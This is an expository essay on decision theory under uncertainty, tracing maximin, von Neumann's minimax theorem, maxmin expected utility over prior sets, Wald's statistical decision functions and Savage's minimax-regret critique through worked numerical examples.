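# Nature as an adversary in decision theory, from Wald's minimax rules to infra-Bayesianism

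## The basic concepts of choosing against an unknown state

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends on facts the agent does not know. A farmer has to sow before knowing the summer's weather, and a doctor often has to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. One approach is to suppose that an opponent picks the unknown facts to do the agent as much harm as possible. The agent then looks for the act that gives the best result against this opponent. Decision theorists call this setup a game against nature.

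Decision theorists defend treating the world as an opponent in several ways, even though the world is as indifferent to the person choosing as the weather is to a farmer's harvest. Their defences range from simply wanting a guarantee to theorems that derive the imagined opponent from conditions on an agent's preferences, and they do not all justify the same rule.

### Acts, states and expected utility

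A standard decision problem has a list of acts, a list of states of nature, and a payoff for each pairing of an act with a state. A state of nature fully describes what the decision-maker does not know and cannot choose. The list of states must cover every possibility relevant to the choice, and exactly one state is true. In the simplest case, the act does not affect which state is true. Carrying an umbrella, for example, does not prevent rain.

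In the standard example, someone planning a long walk can take an umbrella, which is a nuisance, or leave it at home and risk getting soaked. The numbers here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The entries are utilities, numbers that measure how much the walker prefers one outcome to another. If the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6, each act has an expected utility, the average of its payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the states:

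EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(act, state), summed over the states.

Taking the umbrella gives an average utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest average utility, so this walker should take the umbrella.

The advice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If the table is changed so that getting wet is worth 2, walking dry with the umbrella 4 and walking dry without it 8, the order is the same as before. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice reverses. A utility of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 means that the walker is indifferent between that outcome and a fair coin toss between the outcomes worth 0 and 10. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding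 the same number to each, doesn't change the advice, but other changes may alter it.

### Knightian uncertainty

The calculation depended on the figure of 0.6, which the walker may not have. Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) sorts decisions by what the agent knows. Under certainty, each act leads to one definite outcome. Under risk, each act leads to several possible outcomes with probabilities the agent knows. They reserve "uncertainty" for cases where the probabilities are completely unknown or meaningless. When the agent assigns no single probability, many authors now speak of "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight. Economists also call this ambiguity.

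Luce and Raiffa illustrate the difference with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. A scientifically minded farmer knows from experience that when five eggs are good, the sixth is rotten with probability 0.008, so for him breaking it into the bowl is a lottery with known odds. A city boy has five white eggs in the bowl and a sixth that is speckled brown and oddly large. He has no idea what to expect from it, but he must still decide what to do with it.

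He might treat the states as equally likely because he has no reason to favour either, which is the principle of insufficient reason. Its well-known weakness is that its recommendation can depend on how the states are listed. In the umbrella table, even odds give both acts an expected utility of 5. Suppose the walker now splits "no rain" into "sunshine" and "dry but overcast", each still worth 10 without the umbrella. With three equally likely states, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of about 6.7 and taking it still has 5, though neither the weather nor his tastes have changed. Luce and Raiffa raise the same objection with an organism whose states can be listed as staying still or moving, or as staying still, moving left or moving right. A defender can reply that the states should be listed so that they do seem equally likely, but Luce and Raiffa think this reply is weak until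 someone explains what "equally likely" means in practice.

The maximin rule needs no probabilities. It scores each act by its worst payoff, which Luce and Raiffa call the act's security level, and picks the act with the highest security level. Taking the umbrella has a security level of 5 and leaving it has a security level of 0, so the walker takes it. Splitting a column in two doesn't change any act's worst payoff. When the table records losses instead of gains, the rule is called minimax and picks the act whose worst loss is smallest.

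### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

The maximin rule is most natural in games with a real opponent. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) defines a two-person zero-sum game as one in which the two players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of one player's payoffs describes the whole game. The small example below, from Luce and Raiffa, shows the payoffs to a player called Row. The other player, Column, wants the number to be as small as possible.

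| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

A pure strategy is a choice of one row or one column. Row's security levels are 1 for Top and 2 for Bottom, so Row can guarantee at least 2 by playing Bottom. Column can hold Row to at most 3 by playing Left. Pure strategies don't settle what Row gets between 2 and 3, because one player always has a reason to switch. If Row plays Bottom and Column plays Left, Row would do better to switch to Top. Column would then do better to switch to Right, after which Row would switch back to Bottom and Column back to Left.

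A mixed strategy breaks the circle. It is a probability distribution over pure strategies, which the player carries out with a coin, a spinner or a table of random numbers. Let Row play Top with probability x. The average payoff is then

- 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x if Column plays Left;
- 1x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 3x if Column plays Right.

As x grows, Row's average payoff against Left rises and the payoff against Right falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. They are equal at x = 1/2, where both are 2.5. Tossing a fair coin therefore guarantees Row an average of 2.5, which is half a unit more than any pure strategy can guarantee. The same method works for Column. If Column plays Left with probability y, Row gets an average of 1 + 2y from Top and 4 − 2y from Bottom, and these are equal at y = 3/4, where both are again 2.5. Since Row can guarantee an average of 2.5 and Column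 can prevent Row from getting more, 2.5 is the value of the game.

Because the entries are utilities, an average of 2.5 is better than a certain 2, even with a chance of getting only 1. If a player preferred the certain 2, the table would have the wrong utilities for that player. The same preference would be reasonable if the entries were sums of money.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is no accident of the example. Write A for the table of payoffs, p for Row's mixed strategy and q for Column's, so that p · Aq is Row's average payoff. Baez, in *Game Theory (Part 20)*, states the minimax theorem as an equation between two quantities:

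max over p of (min over q of p · Aq) = min over q of (max over p of p · Aq).

The left side is the most that Row can guarantee, and the right side is the least to which Column can hold Row. In any game, the left side is never greater than the right, because Row cannot guarantee more than Column can hold Row to. It is harder to prove that the two sides are equal in every zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. With infinitely many, the equality can fail. Von Neumann later wrote that without this theorem "there could be no theory of games", and Abraham Wald brought it into statistics, with nature as the second player.

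### Who moves first, and what the opponent sees

The left side of the equation also describes play in which Row commits to a strategy and Column replies, and the right side describes the reverse order. With pure strategies, the order matters in the game above, because Row gets 2 when moving first and 3 when moving second. It stops mattering when the players can use mixed strategies. Row can announce a plan to toss a fair coin, and Column gains nothing from knowing it, because Left and Right both yield 2.5. Nisarg Shah, in lecture slides on game theory, states the theorem as the claim that it makes no difference which player in a zero-sum game commits first.

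That holds only if Column sees the probabilities but not how the coin lands. Suppose Column can see the result before choosing. If the coin lands on Top, Column answers with Right and Row gets 1. If it lands on Bottom, Column answers with Left and Row gets 2. Row averages 1.5, which is worse than always playing Bottom. Against an opponent who sees the chosen act, randomising never helps Row and can hurt, so the most Row can guarantee is again 2.

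Anyone who treats nature as an opponent must also specify what nature can see. The umbrella table does not show why this matters, because taking the umbrella is the best guarantee whether or not the walker may toss coins. It does matter in a guessing problem where an agent names one of two states and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Naming either state with certainty guarantees only 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average of 1/2, provided that the state does not depend on how the coin lands.

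It is also unclear why an agent should randomise against nature. The usual reason for randomising in a game is to keep an opponent from predicting one's choice, and here there is no such opponent. Luce and Raiffa point out that once the coin has fallen, the agent holds an ordinary pure act, perhaps one with a poor security level, and is free to ignore the coin and take a safer act instead. An agent who plans to do that never had the higher guarantee of the mixed act. Some defend randomising as a way to commit oneself in advance, like a dieter's wager. Others hold that secrecy is the only good reason to randomise, which would leave mixed acts with no place in a game against nature. Luce and Raiffa leave the dispute open.

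### Nature in the opponent's place

When nature replaces the opponent in a game table, the rows become acts, the columns become states, and nature's mixed strategy becomes a probability distribution over states. Bayesians call this distribution a prior, meaning the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence. Luce and Raiffa note that if the agent knew nature's mixed strategy, its best reply would be the act with the highest expected utility. Expected utility and maximin can therefore use the same table, but they differ in whether the agent has a distribution over states or must prepare for any possible one.

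The argument for maximin is weaker when nature replaces Column. In a real game, Row has reason to expect Column to play the minimax strategy, since it protects Column, and Row's maximin strategy is a best reply to it. Column can reason the same way about Row. Nature has no payoff to protect, so Row has no such reason to expect it to play a minimax strategy. Luce and Raiffa therefore think the picture of a "diabolical Miss Nature" is often misleading, but they do not reject the rule. Extreme caution may still be sensible when the agent knows very little, but the argument for it cannot rest on the opponent's motives.

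### Worst outcome and worst expectation

An agent need not choose between one exact probability and none. Someone who has heard a few forecasts may be confident that the chance of rain lies between 0.2 and 0.4 without being willing to name a figure. A prior set represents this state of mind: it is a set of probability distributions that does the work of the Bayesian's single prior. As Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, observes, Bayesianism is the special case in which the set has one member. A credal set is a prior set that is closed and convex. Closed means that it includes its own boundary, here the figures 0.2 and 0.4 themselves, and convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. (Some authors, Hill among them, use "credal set" more loosely for any set of priors.)

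With a prior set in hand, "the worst case" can mean two different things. The worst outcome of an act is its lowest payoff in any state:

min over states s of u(act, s).

The worst expectation of an act is its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set C:

min over priors p in C of Σ p(s) × u(act, s).

If q is the probability of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10(1 − q), while taking it has an expected utility of 5 for any q. As q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella falls from 8 to 6, so its lowest expected utility in that range is 6, although its worst outcome still has a utility of 0.

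| | Worst outcome | Worst expectation, rain 0.2 to 0.4 | Worst expectation, rain 0.3 to 0.7 | Worst expectation, rain 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A walker who judges each act by its worst outcome takes the umbrella. If the walker instead judges each act by its lowest expected utility, and believes the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4, the umbrella stays at home. The walker would take it if the top of that range were above 0.5. This second rule is called maxmin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later derived it from conditions on preference.

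The last column of the table always matches the first, because the set of all distributions includes the one that puts all its weight on the act's worst state, and no average can fall below the lowest number being averaged. Maximin over states is therefore maxmin expected utility with the largest possible prior set, and ordinary expected utility is the same rule with a set containing only one prior. For sets between these extremes, the imagined opponent can choose any distribution in the set, but chance then draws the state from that distribution.

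The opponent may also choose a different distribution for each act. Suppose the probability of rain can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet that pays 1 if it rains has a worst-case expectation of 0.3, at the bottom of the range. A bet that pays 1 if it stays dry has the same worst-case expectation, at the top of the range. Someone who holds both bets is sure of 1. No single prior could value each bet at 0.3, because the probabilities of rain and dry weather must add up to 1. Following the rule therefore differs from maximising expected utility with a pessimistic prior.

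The order of moves can matter when the set of priors is not convex. Suppose the set in the guessing problem contains only two distributions, one that assigns probability 1 to the first state and one that assigns probability 1 to the second. An agent who must commit first can guarantee an expected utility of 1/2 by tossing a coin. If the opponent must first pick a distribution and reveal it, the agent always guesses right and gets 1. Adding all weighted averages of the two distributions makes the set convex. The opponent can then pick even odds, so the agent gets 1/2 in either order and the equality in von Neumann's theorem holds again. Adding these averages doesn't change the worst-case expected utility of any single act, because expected utility is linear in the prior and so is lowest at one of the two original distributions.

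How cautious the rule is depends almost entirely on the size of the prior set. Hill gives the example of an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. If the set allows every probability of black from 0 to 1, a bet on black ranks below the same bet on an urn with one black ball in a hundred. If the set runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, the bet has a worst-case probability of 0.4 and ranks far above the bet on the second urn. Someone might use the narrower set because of a belief about the urn or because they are more willing to tolerate uncertainty, and Hill reports that the rule does not distinguish between these reasons.

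## Wald's statistical decision theory, 1939 to 1950

The walker in the umbrella problem had to decide without any evidence about the weather. A statistician can usually collect data first, and so needs a rule that gives a decision for every possible result. Abraham Wald, a professor of mathematical statistics at Columbia University, worked out a general theory of such rules between 1939 and 1950. In his theory, nature picks the probability distribution that produces the data, and the statistician picks the rule.

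### Testing, estimation and sampling as one problem

Until about 1940, statisticians had separate theories for testing hypotheses and for estimating unknown quantities, and nearly all of these theories assumed that the whole sample is collected in a single stage. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treats testing and estimation as special cases of one problem. He illustrates it with a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods. The buyer would accept the batch if the proportion of defective items were below some threshold, but inspecting every item costs too much, so the buyer must decide from a sample.

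The problem has four main ingredients: a class of distributions that might have produced the data, a list of final decisions, a loss for each pairing of a distribution with a decision, and a cost for making observations. The true distribution, which belongs to the class, is the state of nature. A decision function is a complete plan that specifies which observations to make first, whether to stop or continue after each possible result, and which final decision to take on stopping. It may randomize any of these choices.

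If F is the true distribution and δ is the decision function, the risk is

r(F, δ) = expected loss from the final decision + expected cost of the observations.

For a fixed δ, this is a function of F, called the risk function of δ. Wald proposes to judge a decision function by its risk function alone.

Several familiar quantities are risks under a particular choice of loss. In hypothesis testing, if the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and the cost of sampling is ignored, the risk is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true and of accepting it when it is false. The latter probability is one minus what Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had called the power of the test. In estimation, if the loss is the squared error and the estimator is right on average, the risk is the estimator's variance. For a confidence interval that covers the true value 95% of the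 time, with a loss of 1 for a miss, the risk is 0.05.

Wald concedes that the loss from accepting a false scientific hypothesis may be hard to quantify, and suggests using losses of 0 and 1 when it is. Where one kind of error causes deaths and another costs money, he allows the statistician to set a limit on the probability of the first kind and apply the theory only to the decision rules that satisfy it.

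Risk functions sometimes show that one rule is better than another whatever the true distribution. Suppose nine observations come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we must decide whether the mean is above or below zero. One rule uses the sign of the sample average and another uses the sign of the sample median. If the true mean is 0.5, the first rule errs with probability about 0.07 and the second with probability about 0.11. The first rule also does better at every other true mean for which an error carries a loss, so Wald calls it uniformly better. In general, one rule is uniformly better than another if its risk is never higher under any distribution and is lower under at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule is uniformly better than it.

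If observations are expensive, another rule can still improve on the average of nine. Wald's alternative takes four observations, stops if their average is far enough from zero, and otherwise takes the other five. When the true mean is far from zero, this rule usually saves five observations and makes hardly any more errors.

### From the 1939 paper to the 1950 book

Wald describes how he reached this general form at the end of the book's first chapter. In a 1939 paper, he introduced the loss and risk functions and studied minimax rules, but only for samples taken in one stage and for non-randomised rules. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, extended those results and connected them with von Neumann's theory of games, but he still considered only samples taken in one stage.

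Wartime work on sequential analysis removed that restriction for hypothesis tests. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes its main product, the sequential probability ratio test. The statistician makes one observation at a time and tracks the ratio of the probability of the data so far under one hypothesis to their probability under the other. Sampling continues while this ratio stays between two fixed bounds and ends when it crosses either. Wald published a textbook on the method in 1947. It is less formal and more elementary than his work on decision functions, according to MacTutor, an online archive of mathematical biographies.

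Papers of 1947 and 1949 then brought sequential sampling into the general theory. The earlier proofs had required the loss to vary continuously with the true distribution and the class of possible distributions to be compact, which roughly means that a finite list of its members can approximate all of them as closely as one likes. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), a paper that shares its title with his later book, proves its main results without either assumption. Wald points out that ordinary problems violate both. The normal distributions with variance 1 and any mean do not form a compact class, and in a test of whether a mean is exactly zero, a loss of 0 or 1 jumps as the mean moves away from zero.

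The book added the design of experiments, so the statistician also chooses which quantities to observe, as an agronomist does when deciding which variety to plant on which plot. Wald credits Charles Stein with the first model to include this choice, and Erich Lehmann with the idea of a complete class of rules, on which the theory's main theorem depends.

### The game and the least favourable prior

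In Wald's game, nature chooses a distribution F and the statistician chooses a decision function δ, each without knowing the other's choice. The statistician's loss is the risk r(F, δ), which is also nature's gain. Nature's mixed strategies are priors over the possible distributions.

- A minimax rule has the lowest possible maximum risk. It minimises, over δ, the largest value of r(F, δ).
- A Bayes rule for a prior has the lowest possible average risk, with the average taken under that prior.
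- A least favourable prior is one under which even the Bayes rule has the highest average risk, so it is nature's best mixed strategy.

A simplified inspection problem, with invented numbers, shows how they fit together. A lot is either good, with one item in ten defective, or bad, with half its items defective. The buyer may inspect one item for free. Rejecting a good lot costs 1 and accepting a bad one costs 3.

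| Rule | Risk if the lot is good | Risk if the lot is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 3 |
| Accept if the item is sound | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Accept if the item is defective | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Always reject | 1 | 0 |

The third rule is inadmissible, because the second has lower risk with a good lot and the same risk with a bad one. Of the four rules, "always reject" has the lowest maximum risk, which is 1. The buyer can lower the maximum risk by randomising. If the buyer rejects the lot when the item is defective and accepts it with probability 5/12 when the item is sound, the risk is 0.625 whether the lot is good or bad.

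Calculating from Nature's side of the game gives the same number. If the lot is good with probability 5/8, the second rule and "always reject" both have an average risk of 0.625, and "always accept" has an average risk of 1.125. Under any other prior, the buyer can achieve an average risk below 0.625. The least favourable prior therefore assigns probability 5/8 to a good lot, and the value of the game is 0.625.

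In *Minimax Procedures*, Kempthorne (2016) describes a minimax rule as the statistician's best choice when the statistician moves first, and the least favourable prior as nature's best choice when nature moves first.

Von Neumann's theorem covers only finite games, but statistical problems usually have infinitely many possible distributions and rules. Wald gives an example of an infinite game with no value. Each player names a positive whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. A player who announces a mixed strategy first will lose almost every time, because the other can then name a large enough number.

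Wald's second chapter gives conditions that exclude such games. In the simplest case, for any chosen margin, some finite list of one player's strategies matches all the others to within that margin in their effect on the payoff. He shows that the other player's strategies then have the same property. Von Neumann's theorem applies to the two finite lists, and the equality carries over to the full game as the margin shrinks to zero. For statistical problems, a weaker condition on nature's side is enough, provided that the statistician's rules meet a weak form of compactness. Nature's distributions need only contain an infinite sequence that comes arbitrarily close to every possible one.

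### Why a minimax rule is a Bayes rule

Suppose the game has a value V and nature has a least favourable prior. Let δ₀ be a minimax rule. Its average risk under the least favourable prior cannot exceed its maximum risk, which is V because δ₀ is minimax. But V is also the lowest average risk that any rule can achieve under that prior. So δ₀ achieves the lowest average risk, which makes it a Bayes rule for that prior.

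A Bayes rule for the least favourable prior is not always minimax. In the inspection problem, "always reject" is a Bayes rule for that prior, but its maximum risk is 1, well above the minimax risk of 0.625. Several rules can tie for the lowest average risk under the least favourable prior, and only some of them also minimize the maximum risk.

With an extra condition, the argument also works in reverse, and this gives the usual method for finding minimax rules. Kempthorne's version starts from a rule that is Bayes for a prior that puts all its probability on distributions where the rule's risk reaches its maximum, r. The rule's average risk under that prior is then r. Because the rule is Bayes, any other rule has an average risk of at least r, and therefore a maximum risk of at least r, so the first rule is minimax. A Bayes rule with constant risk meets the condition automatically, so it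 is enough to find one. Lyapunov notes in *Statistical game* that nature's side of the problem is often easier to solve, which is a practical reason to look for the prior first.

Sometimes no single prior is least favourable. One example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared-error loss, when the mean may be any real number. The sample average has a constant risk of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance and n the number of observations. With σ² = 1 and n = 25, that is 0.04. Under a normal prior with variance 1, the Bayes rule has an average risk of 1/26, or about 0.0385. Under a normal prior with variance 100, it is about 0.03998. As the prior variance grows, the Bayes rule's average risk approaches 0.04 without reaching it. Every rule's maximum risk is at least as large as each of these average risks, so it must be at least 0.04, and the sample average is therefore minimax.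 Wald calls such rules Bayes solutions "in the wide sense".

These results gave two schools that disagreed about priors a common mathematics. Wald held that in many problems one cannot assume a prior exists, and that when one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. But he still needed Bayes rules. For example, when there are just two possible distributions and the sample size is fixed, the Bayes rule accepts the second hypothesis if the ratio of the data's probability under the second to its probability under the first is above a threshold. The prior affects only the threshold. Neyman and Pearson had reached tests of the same form by controlling error probabilities, without a prior.

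### The complete class theorem

A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it is uniformly better. A statistician who judges rules by their risk functions can ignore the rest. Wald proved that, under general conditions, the Bayes rules for all possible priors form a complete class among rules with bounded risk. If nature's strategy space is not compact, the class must also include Bayes rules in the wide sense.

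The proof uses the minimax theorem in a game that Wald constructs for the purpose. Take any rule δ₀ that is not Bayes for any prior, and define a new payoff:

r*(F, δ) = r(F, δ) − r(F, δ₀).

The new payoff measures how much worse δ is than δ₀ under each distribution. The statistician can guarantee 0 in this game by playing δ₀ itself. A minimax rule δ₁ for the new game therefore has a payoff of 0 or less under every distribution, so its risk is never higher than δ₀'s.

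It remains to show that the two rules have different risk functions. By the earlier result, δ₁ is a Bayes rule for some prior in the new game. It is also a Bayes rule for that prior in the original game, because subtracting a term that does not depend on δ lowers every rule's average risk by the same amount. If δ₀ had the same risk function as δ₁, it would be a Bayes rule too, contrary to the assumption. So δ₁ has lower risk somewhere and is uniformly better than δ₀.

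To apply the construction to the inspection problem, suppose the buyer ignores the item and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to accept the lot. The risks are 0.5 for a good lot and 1.5 for a bad one. No prior makes the coin toss a Bayes rule, since "always accept" and "always reject" are never both best under the same prior. In the new game, the minimax rule follows the inspected item with probability 5/6 and rejects outright with probability 1/6. Its risks are 0.25 for a good lot and 1.25 for a bad one, both 0.25 lower than for the coin toss.

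A complete class of Bayes rules can still contain inadmissible ones. If a prior gives some distributions zero probability, two rules can have the same average risk under it even though one does worse on those distributions. Wald shows that a Bayes rule is admissible if all the Bayes rules for its prior have the same risk function. He adds that the general conditions for admissibility still needed thorough study.

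The theorem can also show that a familiar method is inadmissible. Wald returns to estimating a normal mean and assumes that it lies in a finite interval. The sample average is then inadmissible. Moving the estimate to the nearest endpoint whenever the average falls outside the interval still leaves it inadmissible, a result he calls "somewhat surprising". With no limits on the mean, the sample average is minimax.

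### Estimating a proportion

The inspection problem had only two states. A more realistic problem, with a continuous range of states, is to estimate the probability p of success from X successes in n independent trials, with squared error as the loss. Wald attributes the solution to Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, and mentions that Herman Rubin had found it earlier.

The natural estimate is the sample mean X/n, with risk p(1 − p)/n. Its risk is highest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero at either end. To lower the peak, consider estimators that pull the result towards 1/2 by adding a imaginary successes and a imaginary failures:

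(X + a)/(n + 2a).

The risk of such an estimator is its variance plus the square of its bias:

[np(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)²]/(n + 2a)² = [a² + (n − 4a²)p(1 − p)]/(n + 2a)².

The term in p disappears when 4a² = n, so that a = √n/2. The estimator is then

(X + √n/2)/(n + √n),

and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p. It is also the Bayes rule for the beta prior with both parameters equal to √n/2, a bell-shaped distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with its peak at 1/2. A Bayes rule with constant risk is minimax, so this estimator is minimax and the beta prior is least favourable.

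For n = 100, the minimax estimator adds five successes and five failures to the observed counts. After 10 successes in 100 trials, it gives 15/110, or about 0.136, instead of the sample proportion of 0.1. Its risk is about 0.00207 whatever the true probability of success.

| True p | Risk of the sample mean | Risk of the minimax estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
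| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimator's worst-case risk is about 17% lower than the sample mean's, but its risk is more than twice the sample mean's at p = 0.1 and about twenty times as large at p = 0.01. The sample mean has lower risk whenever p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71.

The minimax estimator compares less favourably with the sample mean as the number of trials, n, grows. With 10,000 trials, it has lower risk only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even at p = 1/2 its risk is only about 2% lower. Kempthorne notes that, as n grows, the ratio of its risk to that of the sample mean tends to 1 at p = 1/2 and to something greater than 1 at every other value. The least favourable prior also concentrates more tightly around 1/2 as n grows. This makes sense if an opponent chooses the prior to make estimation hard, but it would be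 odd if the prior described someone's beliefs about p, which should not depend on how many trials the statistician plans to run.

The answer depends just as much on the loss. Kempthorne works the same problem with the squared error divided by p(1 − p), which gives the same error more weight when p is near 0 or 1. The sample mean then has a constant risk of 1/n and is the Bayes rule for the uniform prior, so it is minimax and the uniform prior is least favourable. Anyone who objects to the first estimator's performance at p = 0.01 may really be objecting to how squared error weighs mistakes there.

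Wald gives a second example, also from Hodges and Lehmann, that allows nature much more freedom. The observations may have any common distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the task is to estimate its mean. Among distributions with a given mean, the variance is largest when all the probability is on 0 and 1, which is the binomial case again. The same estimator, with the sum of the observations in place of X, therefore never has a higher risk than in the binomial case. Nature could already force the statistician to accept that risk in the binomial problem, so the estimator is also minimax in the larger one.

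### How far Wald defended the minimax rule

In the first chapter of the book, Wald sets out the correspondence between the decision problem and a two-person game, and writes that it seems complete except at one point. The experimenter wants to minimise the risk, but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. Since the experimenter does not know nature's choice, however, Wald considers it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to behave as if nature did want this.

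Elsewhere in the chapter he claims only that a minimax solution seems, in general, reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. He does not argue that rationality requires the minimax rule, or that it is better than every other way of acting without a prior. In the second chapter he notes that when a game has a value, neither player gains by abandoning a minimax strategy, but that is no reason to expect nature to play one.

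Not knowing nature's choice is a weak reason to treat nature as hostile. An experimenter who knows nothing about p could equally adopt a uniform prior, which under squared error gives a different estimator, (X + 1)/(n + 2). The minimax rule does provide a ceiling on the risk that holds whatever the true distribution is, and this guarantee needs no assumption about nature's motives. The binomial table shows that lowering the maximum risk can raise the risk considerably at other values of p.

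As a second reason for studying the game, Wald writes that the theory of games remains fundamental even for someone unwilling to treat nature as hostile, because it leads to the results on admissible rules and complete classes. The proof of the complete class theorem supports him, since it uses an imaginary opponent only to find a rule with lower risk. But the theorem leaves the statistician with a family of Bayes rules, and choosing one requires a prior or some further principle. Wald tentatively argued for minimax as that principle, and criticism soon followed, beginning with Leonard Savage's in 1951.

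## Savage, Milnor and the first objections to pessimism, 1951 to 1954

The statistician Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). He called the minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic" and wrote that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested" (quoted in teaching material from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics). He also complained that following the rule sometimes means ignoring any amount of relevant evidence. Savage thought the mistake was applying the rule to payoffs, and he proposed a different quantity to minimise.

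### The trouble with worst payoffs

Suppose act A pays 0 in the first state and 100 in the second, while act B pays 1 in both. Maximin picks B, because B's worst payoff is 1 and A's is 0. The agent gives up 99 in the second state to gain 1 in the first, and would still choose B if the 100 were a million. Maximin also rejects randomising between the two, since any chance of choosing A brings the expected payoff in the first state below 1.

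Evidence doesn't help either. Suppose a free test correctly identifies the true state 99% of the time. An agent who follows it averages 0.99 in the first state and 99.01 in the second. Since 0.99 is less than the 1 that B guarantees, maximin recommends B whatever the test result.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 whether or not it is sound. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it is defective. If the ladder is defective, the owner can do no better than −1, and any chance of using it makes the expected result worse. If he judges each policy by its worst expected result, he must therefore throw the ladder away however strongly the tests suggest that it is sound. Even if a test is infallible, following it only ties with throwing the ladder away regardless.

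A statistical example, which Savage takes from Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, has the same fault. Someone watches n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown. He then names a number x between 0 and 1, and pays a fine of (1 − x)² if the next toss is heads and x² if it is tails. The expected fine is

(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Naming 1/2 gives an expected loss of exactly 1/4 whatever p is. No rule can guarantee a smaller expected loss, because when p = 1/2 the second term alone is 1/4. The minimax rule is therefore to name 1/2, even after 90 heads in 100 tosses.

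### Minimising the largest regret

In the coin problem, the term p(1 − p) is the same whatever number the person names. Savage's proposal removes such terms by comparing each act with the best act for the same state:

regret(act, s) = highest payoff of any act in s − u(act, s).

This is statewise regret, which differs from the cumulative regret of a learner in repeated play. The minimax regret rule picks the act whose largest statewise regret is smallest. Savage called statewise regret "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional and might suggest that the person must eventually find out what he missed. The reading he feared is now common. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) presents the rule as advice to make decisions one will not regret, suited to politicians who may have to justify themselves afterwards.

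In the two-act example, A has regrets of 1 and 0, and B has regrets of 0 and 99, so the rule picks A. In the ladder example, throwing the ladder away has a regret of 2 if it is sound, and using it has a regret of 9 if it is defective. Following a test that errs one time in a hundred reduces the largest expected regret to 0.09, so the test is now worth using. In the coin problem, the regret is (x − p)², which makes it the squared-error problem that Wald discussed. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the rule gives an estimate of 95/110, or about 0.864.

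Savage's three-coin example separates the two rules more sharply. The coins are either one penny and two dimes or one dime and two pennies. The player must guess the type of the odd coin and pays 8 for a wrong guess. He may look at one coin first for a fee of 1. Whatever he does, he also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

Under maximin on payoffs, he should guess "penny" without looking, because the worst result always comes with the tax. The tax and the bonus don't affect regret, since no act can change them. If he guesses by tossing a fair coin, his expected regret is 4. If he looks at a coin chosen at random and guesses the opposite type, he is wrong one time in three, so his expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. Savage shows that no other plan has a lower maximum expected regret.

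Minimax regret and ordinary minimax share almost all their mathematics, because minimax regret is minimax applied to a table of regrets. (Vanessa Kosoy later proposed a reduction of minimax regret to maximin for infra-Bayesianism.) In the problems that Wald considered typical, each state has some decision with zero loss, so the two rules agree. Savage had thought minimax regret was Wald's own idea until Wald told him otherwise, though Wald was tentatively sympathetic to it.

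Savage did not claim that minimising regret is always sensible. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The regret is 1 if someone takes the bet and loses, or declines it when it would have won. Minimising regret therefore means tossing a fair coin to decide, although Savage expected his readers to regard betting against obsolescence as a very sound investment.

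Savage would use the minimax regret rule mainly when the largest regret it allows is small, which often happens when observations are cheap. If a friend with a tip from his broker recommends a different act, someone following the rule can answer that his choice cannot cost him more than a small, known amount, while the friend's might cost much more. Savage thought this answer could be reasonable even for someone whose probabilities favoured the friend's act, if those probabilities were too vague to rely on.

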